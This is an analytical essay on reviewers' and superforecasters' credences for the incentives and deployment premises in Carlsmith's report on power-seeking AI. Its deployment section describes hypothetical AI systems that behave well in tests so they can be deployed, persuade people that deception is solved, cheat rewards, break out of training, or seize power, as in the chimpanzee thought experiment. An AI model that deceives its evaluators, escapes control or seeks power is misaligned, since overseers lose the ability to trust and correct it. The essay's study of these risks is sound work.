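Carlsmith's definition is broader, because any system that improves its decisions by simulation also uses simulated consequences to choose its actions. A broader definition makes the premise easier to satisfy, so if Garfinkel had his own definition in mind when he wrote 80%, he should give the premise at least 80% under Carlsmith's. If he used Carlsmith's definition, which was printed on the form, the two figures are directly comparable.

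### How much the agreement is worth

Of the other two reviewers at 80%, Tarsney gave a 55% chance that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, and Wallace gave 10%.

When people agree on a conclusion for different reasons, their agreement can be stronger evidence than if they shared one reason. Two doctors who diagnose a broken wrist, one from an X-ray and the other by examining the patient, are more convincing than two who looked at the same X-ray, because a faulty X-ray would mislead both doctors who relied on it. This advantage shrinks if each doctor thinks the other's method is unreliable, because a patient who trusts them equally then has some reason to doubt both methods.

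Garfinkel doubted the argument that Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner relied on most, but his objection concerned what a system could learn with unlimited experience. He agreed that experience is scarce in practice and that a system able to simulate needs much less of it. Carlsmith's case for usefulness also rests largely on situations that leave little room for trial and error. Both are describing much the same fact, which Carlsmith counts under usefulness and Garfinkel under available techniques. They would both be wrong if developers found a way around the shortage of experience that doesn't involve planning, for example if networks trained on enough records of human behaviour could handle new situations without simulating anything.

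Adding their reasons together would therefore be a mistake. Suppose someone took the 70% for usefulness from the illustration above and, for the remaining 30% of cases, assigned available techniques Garfinkel's full 80%, which was based mainly on them. The result would be 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.80 = 94%, but it would count the scarcity of experience twice.

The two men also did not form their views independently. Carlsmith took much of his list of reasons against APS systems from an unpublished document by Garfinkel, who also suggested the kind of example in which several tools together do a chief executive's planning. Carlsmith's 20% therefore already included some of Garfinkel's doubts before Garfinkel reviewed the report. Their agreement is good evidence that the probability is well above half, since Garfinkel was willing to disagree sharply, as he did on alignment difficulty. It is much weaker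 evidence for 80% over 70% or 90%.

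## Reasons for a lower figure on incentives

Five of the eleven reviewers who gave a figure for incentives put it below 80%. Thorstad gave 20%, Nanda and both anonymous reviewers gave 50%, and Levinstein gave 65%. Carlsmith published a short summary of each reviewer's main objections alongside the figures, and the summaries for three of these five include points relevant to incentives.

Thorstad wanted more clarity about what agentic planning is and how much a system must understand to count as strategically aware. The anonymous software engineer thought that demand for machine-learning solutions might slow, and that developers may need better control over AI decision-making before they can make systems more capable. The anonymous computer scientist was hesitant about the definition of an APS system and wanted more discussion of present and future technology.

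The summaries give no reasons for the other two figures. Nanda's objections are about timelines, warning signs and the neglect of bias in deployment decisions. Levinstein's are mostly about what happens once APS systems exist, such as the balance of power between aligned and misaligned ones.

Thorstad's later work adds little on this premise. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates it and mentions several ways to resist Carlsmith's argument, such as doubting that anyone could build systems powerful enough to disempower humanity by 2070. He doesn't mention doubts about incentives, and he himself disputes the reasons for expecting AI systems to seek catastrophic amounts of power. He doesn't present the list as complete, so the omission is no sign that he has given up his 20% credence.

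### Low on incentives, high on feasibility

The reviewers who put incentives at 80% all thought APS systems less likely to be feasible than Carlsmith did, but none of the five thought so. Multiplying each reviewer's credence in feasibility by their credence in incentives gives their credence that both premises are true.

| Reviewer | Feasible by 2070 | Incentives, if feasible | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
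| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 15% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 33% |
| Anonymous 1 (software engineer) | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Anonymous 2 (computer scientist) | over 99% | 50% | about 50% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 44% |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65% | 80% | 52% |

Except for Thorstad, the reviewers with low figures on incentives gave a higher probability than Wallace, Aschenbrenner and Garfinkel did that, by 2070, APS systems will be feasible and there will be strong incentives to build them.

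One possible explanation is that assuming feasibility gives some reviewers more reason to expect demand than it gives others. Wallace gave feasibility a 10% chance. If APS systems are that hard to build and people manage it anyway, they have probably put a lot of effort into it, which suggests that they wanted such systems. The computer scientist was almost certain that APS systems will be feasible, so the assumption gave this reviewer no such reason.

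### Three doubts that can lower the figure

The incentives premise is less likely if you doubt that people will badly want to automate advanced work, that the automated systems will be planners, or that the planners will need to understand power over humans. The premise's probability is the product of the probabilities of these three claims, each assuming the earlier ones are true. The invented figures below show how different doubts can produce the same overall probability.

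| | Strong demand for automation | Planners, given demand | Strategic awareness, given planners | Incentives premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little doubt | 100% | 85% | 95% | 81% |
| Doubt about demand | 62% | 85% | 95% | 50% |
| Doubt about planners | 100% | 53% | 95% | 50% |
| Doubt about awareness | 100% | 85% | 59% | 50% |
| Some doubt about all three | 60% | 55% | 60% | 20% |

The last row shows that a figure as low as Thorstad's doesn't require near-certainty about anything. But the doubts are linked, because if demand for automation is very strong, people will also pay for planners that do the work better. Setting the second and third figures without accounting for this will make the overall figure too low.

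### Demand for automation

Carlsmith assumes that people will want to automate advanced capabilities, and none of his six credences covers the chance that he is wrong about this. A reviewer who followed the form strictly would therefore have left the software engineer's worry about slowing demand out of the incentives figure, although it is a good reason to think the overall risk is lower.

The best support for the worry comes from a later part of Carlsmith's own report, on how society might correct its mistakes. He observes that people have sometimes avoided technologies that a naive look at the incentives would suggest they'd pursue. Nuclear accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power in countries such as the United States, and people have refrained from human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. Carlsmith also thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear weapons in the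 world than there were in 2021. Similar reactions could shrink the market for AI. In these cases, though, the original incentives often remained and other considerations outweighed them, so some of these examples bear more on whether people will deploy APS systems than on whether they will have incentives to build them.

The demand for AI agents in 2025 and 2026 largely removes the doubt about demand. These systems, mostly based on language models, carry out tasks in many steps, using tools such as web browsers and code editors. Businesses pay for them on a large scale, above all to write software, and Carlsmith lists engineering among the advanced capabilities. Demand could still fall, but the premise covers the whole period to 2070, so a slump in 2045 would not make it false if people had already had strong incentives to build feasible APS systems in 2035. A slump would matter if it began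 before such systems were feasible.

The software engineer's other point, about control, seems to belong under alignment difficulty, not incentives. The incentives premise assumes that APS systems are feasible. If developers can't make AI much more capable without better control over its decisions, they will have that control by the time APS systems are feasible. A planner that its owners can control is more attractive than one they can't, so the incentives should be stronger. Wallace similarly suspected that learning how to build APS systems at all is closely connected with understanding their goals, and he gave 80% for incentives and 30% for alignment difficulty. The engineer gave 80% for alignment difficulty, twice Carlsmith's figure, so the point about control can't have lowered that estimate much.

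### Whether the work needs planners

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding a shape by experiment can take a laboratory months or years, and drug researchers value AlphaFold's predictions, but the program doesn't choose among courses of action. If most advanced work can be broken into tasks like this one, companies could automate much of it without building an APS system.

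Someone must still decide which proteins to study and what to do with the answers. The sceptic can reply that people will keep doing this, since a few well-paid planners cost little compared with the work their tools do. Carlsmith writes that the tasks people want done contain "strategically-aware agentic planning shaped holes". He accepts that leaving these holes unfilled by AI would reduce the risk, but argues that it would greatly limit what AI is good for. He refers readers who disagree to Eric Drexler, who has argued that superhuman ability could come from many narrow services rather than general agents. Carlsmith replies only that many of Drexler's arguments are directed at agents that improve themselves or have unbounded goals, which Carlsmith's premise doesn't require.

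Garfinkel made a similar point about how people work. A network of thousands of people with different skills, along with many pieces of software, built the International Space Station. He expected automated science and engineering to remain fairly modular too, and suggested that the definition of an APS system might exclude a loose network of thousands of separate models. If it does, a reviewer who expected modular automation would have to give a much lower figure for incentives.

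Carlsmith cautioned against concluding from modularity that none of the problems he described would arise. He argued that finding specialised parts in a neural network matters only if it helps engineers to understand or control the network. But he granted that thinking of a system as an agent might mislead. Google is an agent in some sense, but predicting its behaviour by imagining a very big human would often fail. He also agreed with Garfinkel that there would be more hope if power-seeking arose only from the interaction of many systems than if individual systems sought power.

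The agents of 2025 and 2026 are evidence against the low figures. Carlsmith gave writing complex code as an example of a task that seemed to need high-level planning but might not. For longer programming jobs, developers have since turned to agents that make a plan, carry it out, test the result and change course if the test fails. Narrow tools are still in use, but for at least one very valuable kind of work, customers are buying systems that plan. This is weaker evidence about fields such as military strategy or running a company, where failures are serious and an agent can't easily test whether its plan worked.

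### Whether planners need to understand power

As Carlsmith understood the technology in 2021, a self-driving car is a planner without strategic awareness. It chooses a route from something like a map and makes short-term predictions about other traffic, but it can't use these to predict what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. Many planners could be like this. A system that schedules deliveries for a warehouse needs a good model of shelves, lorries and opening hours, but it would work just as well without knowing who owns the warehouse.

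The doubt weakens as the work becomes more general. Garfinkel gives the example of an autonomous weapons system, which has to predict the important consequences of its actions, including people's deaths. It may be very hard to build one that can do this but can't predict that killing its overseer would prevent the overseer from shutting it down.

The doubt is weaker still for agents based on language models, because their developers start from a system trained on text about almost everything rather than widening a narrow one. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused, on the ground that its goal would be to save lives efficiently and not to cause needless harm. Thorstad takes this as evidence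 that advanced systems won't follow badly specified goals to absurd extremes. But a system that understands people's aims this well probably also understands that people can turn it off. Thorstad's evidence about alignment is therefore also a reason to expect strategic awareness, and so to raise the figure for incentives.

Carlsmith requires an AI system both to know relevant facts and to use them in its plans. Current agents show that the most successful way of building them provides the knowledge with almost no extra effort, but they are weaker evidence of how often ordinary work will require using it. An agent fixing a fault in a payroll program, for example, may never need to think about who could switch it off.

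### Doubts about the definition

Thorstad and the computer scientist asked what would count as planning, which more evidence about AI agents can't settle. Carlsmith calls a system a planner if people can predict its behaviour by assuming that it uses a model of the world to choose actions that serve its objectives. It need not plan all the time, maximise any mathematical quantity or have long-term goals, and a system that plans only when given a task still counts. By this standard MuZero, a program that learns how a game works and plans its moves, is a planner, but thermostats and forest fires are not. Carlsmith listed muddiness about concepts like this one among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead.

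A coding agent given one job at a time clearly qualifies under this definition. A reader who thinks a planner must have lasting aims of its own would disagree, and could accept every fact about the agents on sale in 2026 and still give 50%. Strategic awareness is also open to interpretation, since Carlsmith says it comes in degrees. Lifland wanted more clarity about it too, but gave 90% for incentives, so uncertainty about the definition doesn't necessarily lead to a lower figure.

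Garfinkel used the example of a couch potato to show how broad the definition is. This person stays home playing video games, runs a few errands, considers going to the gym but decides against it, and knows what power is. Carlsmith agreed that the couch potato is a strategically aware planner, and added that the hard question is whether people can build something equally unthreatening that also outperforms humans at science, strategy or persuasion.

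A broad definition of planning, one that includes artificial couch potatoes, makes strong incentives more likely than a narrow definition does, but a smaller share of the systems it covers will be dangerous. The same reader might give 90% for incentives and 30% for alignment difficulty under the broad definition, and 45% and 60% under the narrow one. Both pairs multiply to 27%. Nanda and the software engineer both gave 50% for incentives, then 70% and 80% respectively for alignment difficulty. A narrow definition would produce this pattern, but other reasons could too. Thorstad gave 20% for incentives but only 0.1% for alignment difficulty, so a narrow definition can't explain his low estimate of the risk.

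## Reasons for a higher figure on incentives

Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave the incentives premise 90%, the highest figure among the reviewers, and the superforecasters' median also reached 90% in May 2023. Going from Carlsmith's 80% to 90% halves the probability that the premise is false. His doubt was mostly about worlds where AI systems that don't plan do the valuable work, so people who give 90% or more must think such worlds are less likely than he did.

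### Short timelines and many buyers

In summarising Kokotajlo's review, Carlsmith noted only that he considered strong incentives "highly likely". One possible reason is that he expected APS systems early, with a median date of 2030. If he was right, much the same companies that were training large models in 2021 will build the first APS systems, probably with descendants of the same methods. A rival technology would have little time to overtake those methods. An APS system that becomes feasible only in 2065 would arrive in an economy that nobody in 2021 could describe in detail, perhaps one already full of other advanced machines. A forecaster with short timelines puts less probability on such scenarios. A median of 2030 also leaves forty years before 2070 for the incentives to appear.

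Lifland's general complaint about the report supports high figures for many of the premises. He thought that readers who go through the premises in order tend to picture a particular system and ask whether it will go wrong, so they underestimate how many companies and governments could build one. He thought people should instead estimate how likely the world is to reach a position in which nobody will deploy a dangerous system, much as board game players look for "win conditions", positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. He also thought people avoid very high probabilities because these feel overconfident, even when the number of actors justifies them.

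Carlsmith agreed that the chance of reaching such a position is important and that he could have stressed it more, but he thought a broader focus on winning would bring in too many other questions, such as whether people will misuse AI systems that work as intended.

Lifland was thinking mainly about catastrophe, but his point about numbers also applies to incentives. If APS systems are feasible, the premise is false only if no important group of buyers ever has a strong reason to want them before 2070. Suppose there are 20 possible buyers, such as armies, banks and drug companies, and each has an independent 30% chance of having a strong reason. The chance that at least one does is

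1 − 0.70²⁰ ≈ 99.9%.

But the buyers' decisions aren't independent, because they all choose from the same technology. If there is a 10% chance that some other kind of AI is better for every buyer, the figure falls to 0.90 × 99.9%, or about 90%, and adding more buyers can't raise it above 90%. Lifland's argument is a good answer to doubts about particular markets, but a much weaker one to Carlsmith's main doubt, which is about the technology.

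### The superforecasters' individual answers

The 21 superforecasters first answered on their own. The table compares their individual figures on incentives with those of the eleven earlier reviewers who gave a figure.

| Credence in the incentives premise | Earlier reviewers | Superforecasters, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50% | 1 | 3 |
| 50% to 79% | 4 | 5 |
| 80% to 89% | 4 | 4 |
| 90% to 99% | 2 | 7 |
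| 100% | 0 | 2 |
| *Median* | 80% | 85% |
| *Mean* | 67% | 77% |

The superforecasters' answers ranged from 20% to 100%, about as widely as the reviewers', but more of them were near the top. The most common answer was 95%, given by four people. Ten of the 21 superforecasters counted as AI experts, and their median was 89.5%, against 82% for the other eleven. This gap is only weak evidence that people who know more about AI give higher figures, because the groups are small and the experts' answers went as low as 30%.

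Superforecasters who doubted feasibility gave about the same figures for incentives as those who thought it likely. The seven who put feasibility at 35% or less had a median of 90% on incentives, and the nine who put it at 80% or more had a median of 89%. If assuming feasibility had commonly given doubters an extra reason to expect strong incentives, as suggested for Wallace and others, the doubters' figures should have been higher.

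People with very different views of the danger from AI find the case for a high figure on incentives convincing, so a reader can't dismiss it as a product of pessimism. Nine superforecasters gave 90% or more for incentives, and the median of their overall probabilities of catastrophe was 0.1%. The two who gave 100% put the overall probability at practically zero, because they thought deployed systems would almost never cause a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave 90% for incentives, and their overall probabilities were 65% and 30%.

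The group's median rose from 85% to 90% by May 2023, perhaps because discussion persuaded some doubters or because newcomers gave higher figures.

In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) gave three reasons why the exercise had changed his overall view only somewhat. The superforecasters' written arguments had not moved him much. He was unsure how far to defer to their numbers alone, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. And he already expected other thoughtful people to see less risk than he did.

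The first two reasons also apply to incentives, but the third doesn't, because the superforecasters were more confident in this premise than Carlsmith was. He also accepted that he should lower his estimate of the risk at least a little, since he would have raised it if their numbers had been higher. By the same reasoning, their 90% on incentives is some reason to raise his 80%. He didn't publish a new figure for the premise.

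### The LessWrong dispute over the 80%

A later argument in the comments on a LessWrong post, *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, put the case for a higher figure much more bluntly. The post, by someone at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that trying to persuade AI companies to adopt cheap safety measures is good for a person's thinking, because the companies' staff know the subject well and notice bad arguments.

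A critic asked how, in that case, the "moderates" at Open Philanthropy had come to believe things that now looked absurd, such as Carlsmith's 5% estimate, which the critic said involved "only an 80% chance anyone would even try to build agentic AI". The critic argued that people become moderates by believing whatever sounds reasonable to those around them. Other participants called the critic Eliezer, and Eliezer Yudkowsky has made a similar complaint under his own name. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused Carlsmith of reaching 5% through the multiple-stage fallacy, but did not mention the 80%.

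Another commenter replied that the critic's description was false for two reasons. First, people may try to build something without a strong incentive to do so. Hobbyists still build steam engines, although hardly anyone has a strong economic reason to. Second, "agentic AI" is a much broader category than APS systems, which must also have advanced capability and strategic awareness.

The second reason is decisive. MuZero already met Carlsmith's standard for planning when he wrote in 2021, so the probability that someone would try to build agentic AI was 100%. His 80% must have been for something narrower. The critic accepted the correction.

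The replier thought the report was wrong in important ways, partly because AI could take over even without strong incentives to build APS systems. The replier still put the incentives premise at about 90%, though that figure might depend a lot on what "strong incentives" means.

Another commenter challenged even the 90% figure, asking whether it was a judgement in hindsight and, if not, offering to bet against it with a third party as judge. The commenter suggested testing whether people were spending more than $1 billion a year on building APS systems, a definition they thought Carlsmith would have accepted in 2021. They had trouble imagining any definition that people's efforts didn't already meet.

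The replier said 90% was their current view, but for incentives much larger than $1 billion, and specifically incentives to build APS systems when they become feasible. On further thought, they said the figure might be more like 95%, though 90% didn't seem crazy. They were also very confident that people would already pay more than $50 billion for a strong APS system if anyone could sell them one.

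The two sides therefore agreed about the present, but the would-be bettor thought current efforts to build APS systems were enough to make the premise true. The replier wanted to know what people will choose once the systems exist. Similarly, a town may have a strong reason to spend heavily on planning a tram line, but little reason to build it if electric buses are cheaper by the time engineers can do so.

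Participants in the thread then debated whether Carlsmith's estimate had been unreasonable in 2021. One objected to people calling the answer "blindingly obvious" after the event, and argued that only advance predictions should earn credit. A defender of the critic replied that the criticism was meant to identify a faulty way of thinking, which people can do in hindsight even if they would have made the same mistake at the time.

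The arithmetic favours the objector, at least on this premise. Suppose someone trusts two forecasters equally, one of whom gave the premise 95% and the other 80%, and it turns out to be true. The probability that the first forecaster is the better guide rises only from 50% to

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

If the premise had turned out to be false, it would have fallen to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%. So even if the premise turned out to be true, that would be little evidence that Carlsmith had reasoned badly. The critic would need to find a fault in his reasons for giving a 20% chance that the premise is false.

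### Systems that narrowly miss the definition

The replier's remaining 5% to 10% came mainly from the possibility that, once APS systems are feasible, a design that narrowly fails the definition will be more competitive, such as a system that does the work without strategic awareness.

In a hypothetical 2040, businesses and governments spend $2 trillion a year on AI, and APS systems have been feasible for two years. The most successful products are teams of specialised planners. One planner designs chemical processes, another writes software and another schedules factories. Each has an excellent model of its own field but no model of who controls what, and the team as a whole lacks one too.

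Suppose a typical project costs $1,000 with one of these teams and $3,000 with an APS system. The team makes a serious mistake in 2% of projects and the APS system in 1%. If a serious mistake costs the customer $50,000, the expected costs are:

- specialised team: $1,000 + 0.02 × $50,000 = $2,000
- APS system: $3,000 + 0.01 × $50,000 = $3,500

Customers buy the specialised teams, and few use APS systems. The incentives premise is false, even though people want AI enough to spend $2 trillion a year on it.

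The premise could easily become true in this world, however. The APS system prevents one serious mistake in every hundred projects and costs $2,000 more per project, so it becomes the better choice when a mistake costs more than $200,000. A failed drug trial, a bad merger or a lost battle costs far more than that. So the premise is false only if the specialised teams also do about as well as APS systems in the fields where mistakes are most expensive, or if those fields are too small to matter. Carlsmith expected planning and an understanding of power to help most in these fields. A reader who finds both conditions unlikely has good grounds for a credence of 90% or more in the premise.

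The replier's second reason for caution was that other kinds of AI might automate the whole economy first, and APS systems might become attractive only long afterwards. The replier didn't want to count that as strong incentives, because it would be so different from the situation Carlsmith had in mind. The premise as worded would include it, as long as the incentives appeared by 2070. The replier also mentioned "radical superbabies", meaning children with greatly enhanced abilities, who might change the world before anyone can build an APS system. People who read the premise literally should not lower their estimate for most of these cases, and should therefore give a slightly higher figure than the replier's.

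### How strong is "strong"?

One participant in the thread searched the report for two minutes and was surprised to find little indication of what counts as strong incentives. The thread contains two dollar figures, $1 billion a year of actual spending and $50 billion that people would pay if they could. These measure different things, since developers can spend a billion dollars on a product that nobody ends up buying, and people may be willing to pay a large sum for something that nobody is yet trying to build.

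A deeper problem with a fixed sum is that the incentive to build one thing depends on the alternatives. Suppose a company could earn $2 billion a year by selling an APS system and $1.9 billion by selling a tool that doesn't plan. The APS system would easily pass the $1 billion test, but the company would give up only $100 million a year by choosing the tool. A government might spend just $300 million on a system for planning military operations and still refuse to give it up, because it believes the system will decide a war and nothing else can do the job.

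The second case seems much closer to what Carlsmith's argument needs, which is incentives strong enough to keep people interested in APS systems when safe ones prove hard to build. A company that loses $100 million a year by switching to a safer product may well switch after the first bad accident, but the government with no alternative probably won't. "Strong" here describes how much buyers would lose by doing without planning and strategic awareness, and total spending is only a rough guide to that loss.

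The high figures also depend on what "strong" means. If it means a billion dollars a year, someone could reasonably give 99% in 2026. If it means that most large organisations would lose heavily by using anything else, even 90% is ambitious, because it is also a claim about every rival product.

### What people pay for

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has filed an S-1, the form on which companies must report their financial accounts to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Invitation for bets*, a forum post whose writer offers to bet against significant near-term automation of work by language models, reports that the filing showed Anthropic's revenue growing 112-fold from 2023 to 2025, an average of more than tenfold a year.

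Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that even if it had earned only $10 million in 2023, it would have earned $1.12 billion in 2025. So its customers alone were very probably paying more than the $1 billion a year that the would-be bettor suggested as a test. The comparison isn't exact, because the bettor had in mind spending by developers, but customers' payments are better evidence for Carlsmith's purposes, as they are with tables.

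Total revenue overstates spending on agents by an unknown amount, because people also use Anthropic's models to answer questions, summarise documents and draft letters. A customer who pays only for these uses has shown no demand for planning.

Even a precise figure for agents would not resolve the replier's doubt, which was about which product will win. In 1995 people bought huge numbers of rolls of film. A forecaster could have correctly concluded that they would still want photographs in 2015, but would have been wrong to expect them to still buy as much film. Similarly, spending on Claude in 2025 shows that people want the work done, but not that an APS system will be the best way to do it in 2035.

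We also can't tell from sales figures whether the products people buy already meet Carlsmith's three conditions. Coding agents plan, but it is still unclear how much strategic awareness they use when planning. Whether they have advanced capability depends on the task, because the best humans still lead in some fields but no longer in others.

This matters a great deal for the figure. If current agents, or the versions that will soon replace them, are APS systems, then such systems have become feasible and people are already paying for them, so the premise is almost certainly true. Suppose a reader gives this a 60% chance, gives the premise 99% if so, and keeps Carlsmith's 80% otherwise:

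0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.80 ≈ 91%.

A reader who gives today's agents only a 20% chance of qualifying would reach about 84%. To stay at the 50% that Nanda and both anonymous reviewers gave in 2021, this reader would have to give the premise about 38% if today's agents fall short. That would mean expecting buyers to reject systems that plan, or systems that plan and understand power, after spending heavily on systems that come close to doing both.

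## Whether developers would deploy systems they had reason to doubt

Strong incentives to build APS systems would not by themselves lead people to use unsafe ones. Carlsmith points out that if engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see constant crashes. If developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, they will probably have trouble selling them long before the robots have killed many cats. Developers also lose money when their products fail. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

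Carlsmith asks why anyone would deploy an APS system that will in fact seek power in unintended ways. The decision depends on how likely the decision-makers think it is that the system is unsafe, and on what they expect to gain or lose in either case. They may misjudge the probability because they tested too little, or because the system later meets situations the tests didn't cover. They may also suspect a problem and deploy the system anyway, hoping to profit before the trouble starts or to contain it when it does.

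### The four factors

Carlsmith picks out four things that make a bad decision more likely: externalities and competition, a growing number of actors, the usefulness of misaligned systems, and deception.

Externalities are costs that fall on people other than the one who decides. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where emitters don't pay for most of the harm they cause. The invented figures below show how externalities could affect a company's decision whether to release an AI system, and how a competitor makes the problem worse.

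| Whose interests count | Gain if safe | Loss if unsafe | Cost of holding back | Release if the chance that it is unsafe is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's | $10 billion | $40 billion | none | 20% |
| The company's, with a rival about to release | $10 billion | $40 billion | $15 billion | 50% |
| Everyone's | $10 billion | $1 trillion | none | 1% |

If *p* is the chance that the system is unsafe, the company's expected profit from releasing it is 10(1 − *p*) − 40*p* billion dollars, which is positive when *p* is below 20%. If a rival is releasing its own system and holding back would cost the company $15 billion in lost business, the company does better by releasing whenever *p* is below 50%. In both cases it would release a system with a 10% chance of being unsafe, even though society's expected loss would be $91 billion. The rival can reason the same way, so each company's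 willingness to take risks increases the pressure on the other.

Carlsmith doesn't claim that this must happen. Drug companies also race to be first, but regulation, legal liability and the market seem to have kept their safety standards up. He also finds the comparison with climate change imperfect, because emitters do little harm to themselves, whereas a bad enough AI failure could quickly kill the people who released the system. But any one release might add only a little to that danger, and people have often risked their lives for power, military victory or scientific discovery.

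The number of actors matters because, once one organisation can build APS systems, more and more others will become able to, unless someone prevents it. Some of them will be overconfident or will care little about harm to others. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winning bidder at an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value. In the same way, the developer who releases a system of doubtful safety will tend to be the one who most overestimated how safe it is.

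If ten developers each build the same kind of unsafe system, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly passing it as safe, the chance that at least one passes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. With three developers, it is 27%. If they all rely on the same test, with the same blind spot, the chance stays at 10% however many there are. Carlsmith notes that the safety of different developers' systems may well be correlated, most obviously because practical alignment may be easy or hard for everyone. But he also worries that developers who devote less to safety can devote more to capability, so the least careful may end up with the most powerful systems.

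Usefulness adds to the danger but also limits it, since nobody will intentionally deploy a system that is useless because it ignores instructions or cheats its way to a reward whenever it can. The systems to worry about are those that work very well in testing but are still liable to seek power in some later situation.

Deception makes such systems harder to recognise. An APS system with long-term objectives may achieve more of them once deployed, which gives it a reason to behave well during tests. Carlsmith expects early systems to deceive clumsily, like children whose lies adults easily spot. People will learn from these attempts, but learning to catch children doesn't teach them to catch adults much cleverer than themselves. A deceptive system would also have a reason to convince people that they had solved the problem of deception.

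A system might also get out without anyone choosing to release it, for instance by breaking out of its training environment. Carlsmith considers this "unintentional deployment" possible but puts more weight on people's decisions to release systems.

### The superintelligent chimpanzees

Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to illustrate how a system's usefulness can tempt people to deploy it. Scientists genetically engineer chimpanzees that are much more intelligent than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for low-stakes intellectual work. With the right rewards, the chimpanzees can design vaccines, find cures for cancer, and devise excellent military or political strategies. But they don't care about helping people, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food and entertainment.

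Then a new pandemic begins, and everyone knows that the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. Carlsmith thinks the pressure to use them would be very strong. Some politicians would use them to win elections and some companies to make a billion dollars, and those who refused would lose to those who used them. Even if the chimpanzees cooperated sincerely at first, people would give them more and more work in more and more places, until some of them met a situation in which taking power would benefit them more than cooperating.

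In his reply to Aschenbrenner, Carlsmith said that some of the chimpanzees might deceive people, but that he could also imagine them gaining a lot of power simply because they were so useful and profitable. The example is therefore a response to the view that unsafe systems will spread only if nobody can tell they are unsafe.

The argument is less convincing about how much control people would have to give up. Doctors could test a vaccine designed by a chimpanzee in ordinary clinical trials without letting the chimpanzee out of its cage. A general can't test a chimpanzee's battle plan in the same way, and has to trust it or do without it. So the argument is strongest for work that people can't check before they rely on it, or that they have to do too quickly to check.

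### How the reviewers responded

The reviewers gave no separate probability for deployment. The closest figures are their probabilities for the alignment difficulty and high-impact failures premises, but these also depend on how hard each reviewer thought it would be to make AI systems safe.

Garfinkel is the clearest example, since this part of the report changed his views more than any other. He said that the chimpanzee example "helped to move me a bit". He had already come across many of the report's other points in drafts and conversations, so they were less likely to change his mind. Yet he gave alignment difficulty only 15%, and high-impact failures 50%.

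His low figure came from technical optimism. He pointed out that anyone can make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers will produce exploding ones. He thought it an open question whether AI systems that kill everyone are more like exploding trousers or crashing planes. If developers consistently penalise violent and coercive behaviour, he couldn't easily see how training would produce a system that tries to conquer the world, because the trainers would have to reward worse and worse behaviour for a long time without noticing.

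Carlsmith replied that he was much more worried about trainers rewarding good behaviour that a system produces for bad reasons, such as to gain power later. If that happens, a developer could do everything Garfinkel describes and still have a dangerous system that looks ready to release. Garfinkel's figures may be a little lower than his considered view. In a comment on Carlsmith's post of the reviews, he said the 0.4% his figures implied had surprised him, and that he would have predicted something closer to a couple of percent.

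Aschenbrenner expected commercial pressure to filter out the worst systems, because people won't buy an AI system unless it does roughly what they want. He thought developers would therefore solve the more basic alignment problems anyway, and that the unsafe systems they deployed would be "only subtly misaligned". He imagined one that maximises GDP without hacking the statistics, but neglects opera because it doesn't appreciate the intrinsic value of culture. Carlsmith doubted that a world run by such a system would be nearly as pleasant as this suggests, because GDP might stop tracking human welfare once a very powerful system was maximising it.

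Aschenbrenner also thought society is far too cautious about new technology. He complained that the authorities had halted the Johnson & Johnson Covid-19 vaccine over extremely rare side effects in the middle of a pandemic. No country ran human challenge trials in 2020, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, although he thought such trials could have brought a vaccine forward by six months or more and given a country that ran them a huge competitive advantage. If competition couldn't make governments take that risk, he saw little reason to expect it to make people reckless with AI.

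Carlsmith agreed that this caution was worth keeping in mind, but said that some examples point the other way, including gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous or more infectious to study them. The examples differ in who must give permission. Public authorities could forbid the vaccine and the trials, and officials have good reason to fear blame for harm they allow. A laboratory that wants to modify a virus needs far fewer people to agree, and those who would catch the virus if it escaped aren't among them. Aschenbrenner's examples are therefore good evidence about AI if developers must get permission before they release a system, and much weaker evidence if they can decide for themselves.

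Even so, Aschenbrenner kept Carlsmith's 40% and 65% for the two premises that mention deployment. He said that the vast majority of the 40% was for subtle misalignment, and he kept the 65% because damage on the scale of climate change seemed quite plausible to him. His optimism appears in the later figures, such as his 50% for catastrophe against Carlsmith's 95%. He and Carlsmith therefore disagreed about deployment even though they gave the same figures for the premises that mention it.

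Nanda thought the discussion focused too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and too little on bias. In the table above, the company should hold back if the chance that its system is unsafe is 30% and no rival is about to release. But a team that has spent three years on the system may persuade itself that the chance is 15%, and release it against the company's own interests. Carlsmith does count prestige and the thrill of scientific progress among the benefits of deployment, but Nanda's concern was that developers may misjudge the costs and benefits.

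Nanda's 70% for alignment difficulty is well above Carlsmith's 40%. This fits the view that people will too easily find unsafe systems attractive, but a belief that alignment is technically hard would also raise the figure. Nanda's 63% for high-impact failures is almost the same as Carlsmith's 65%.

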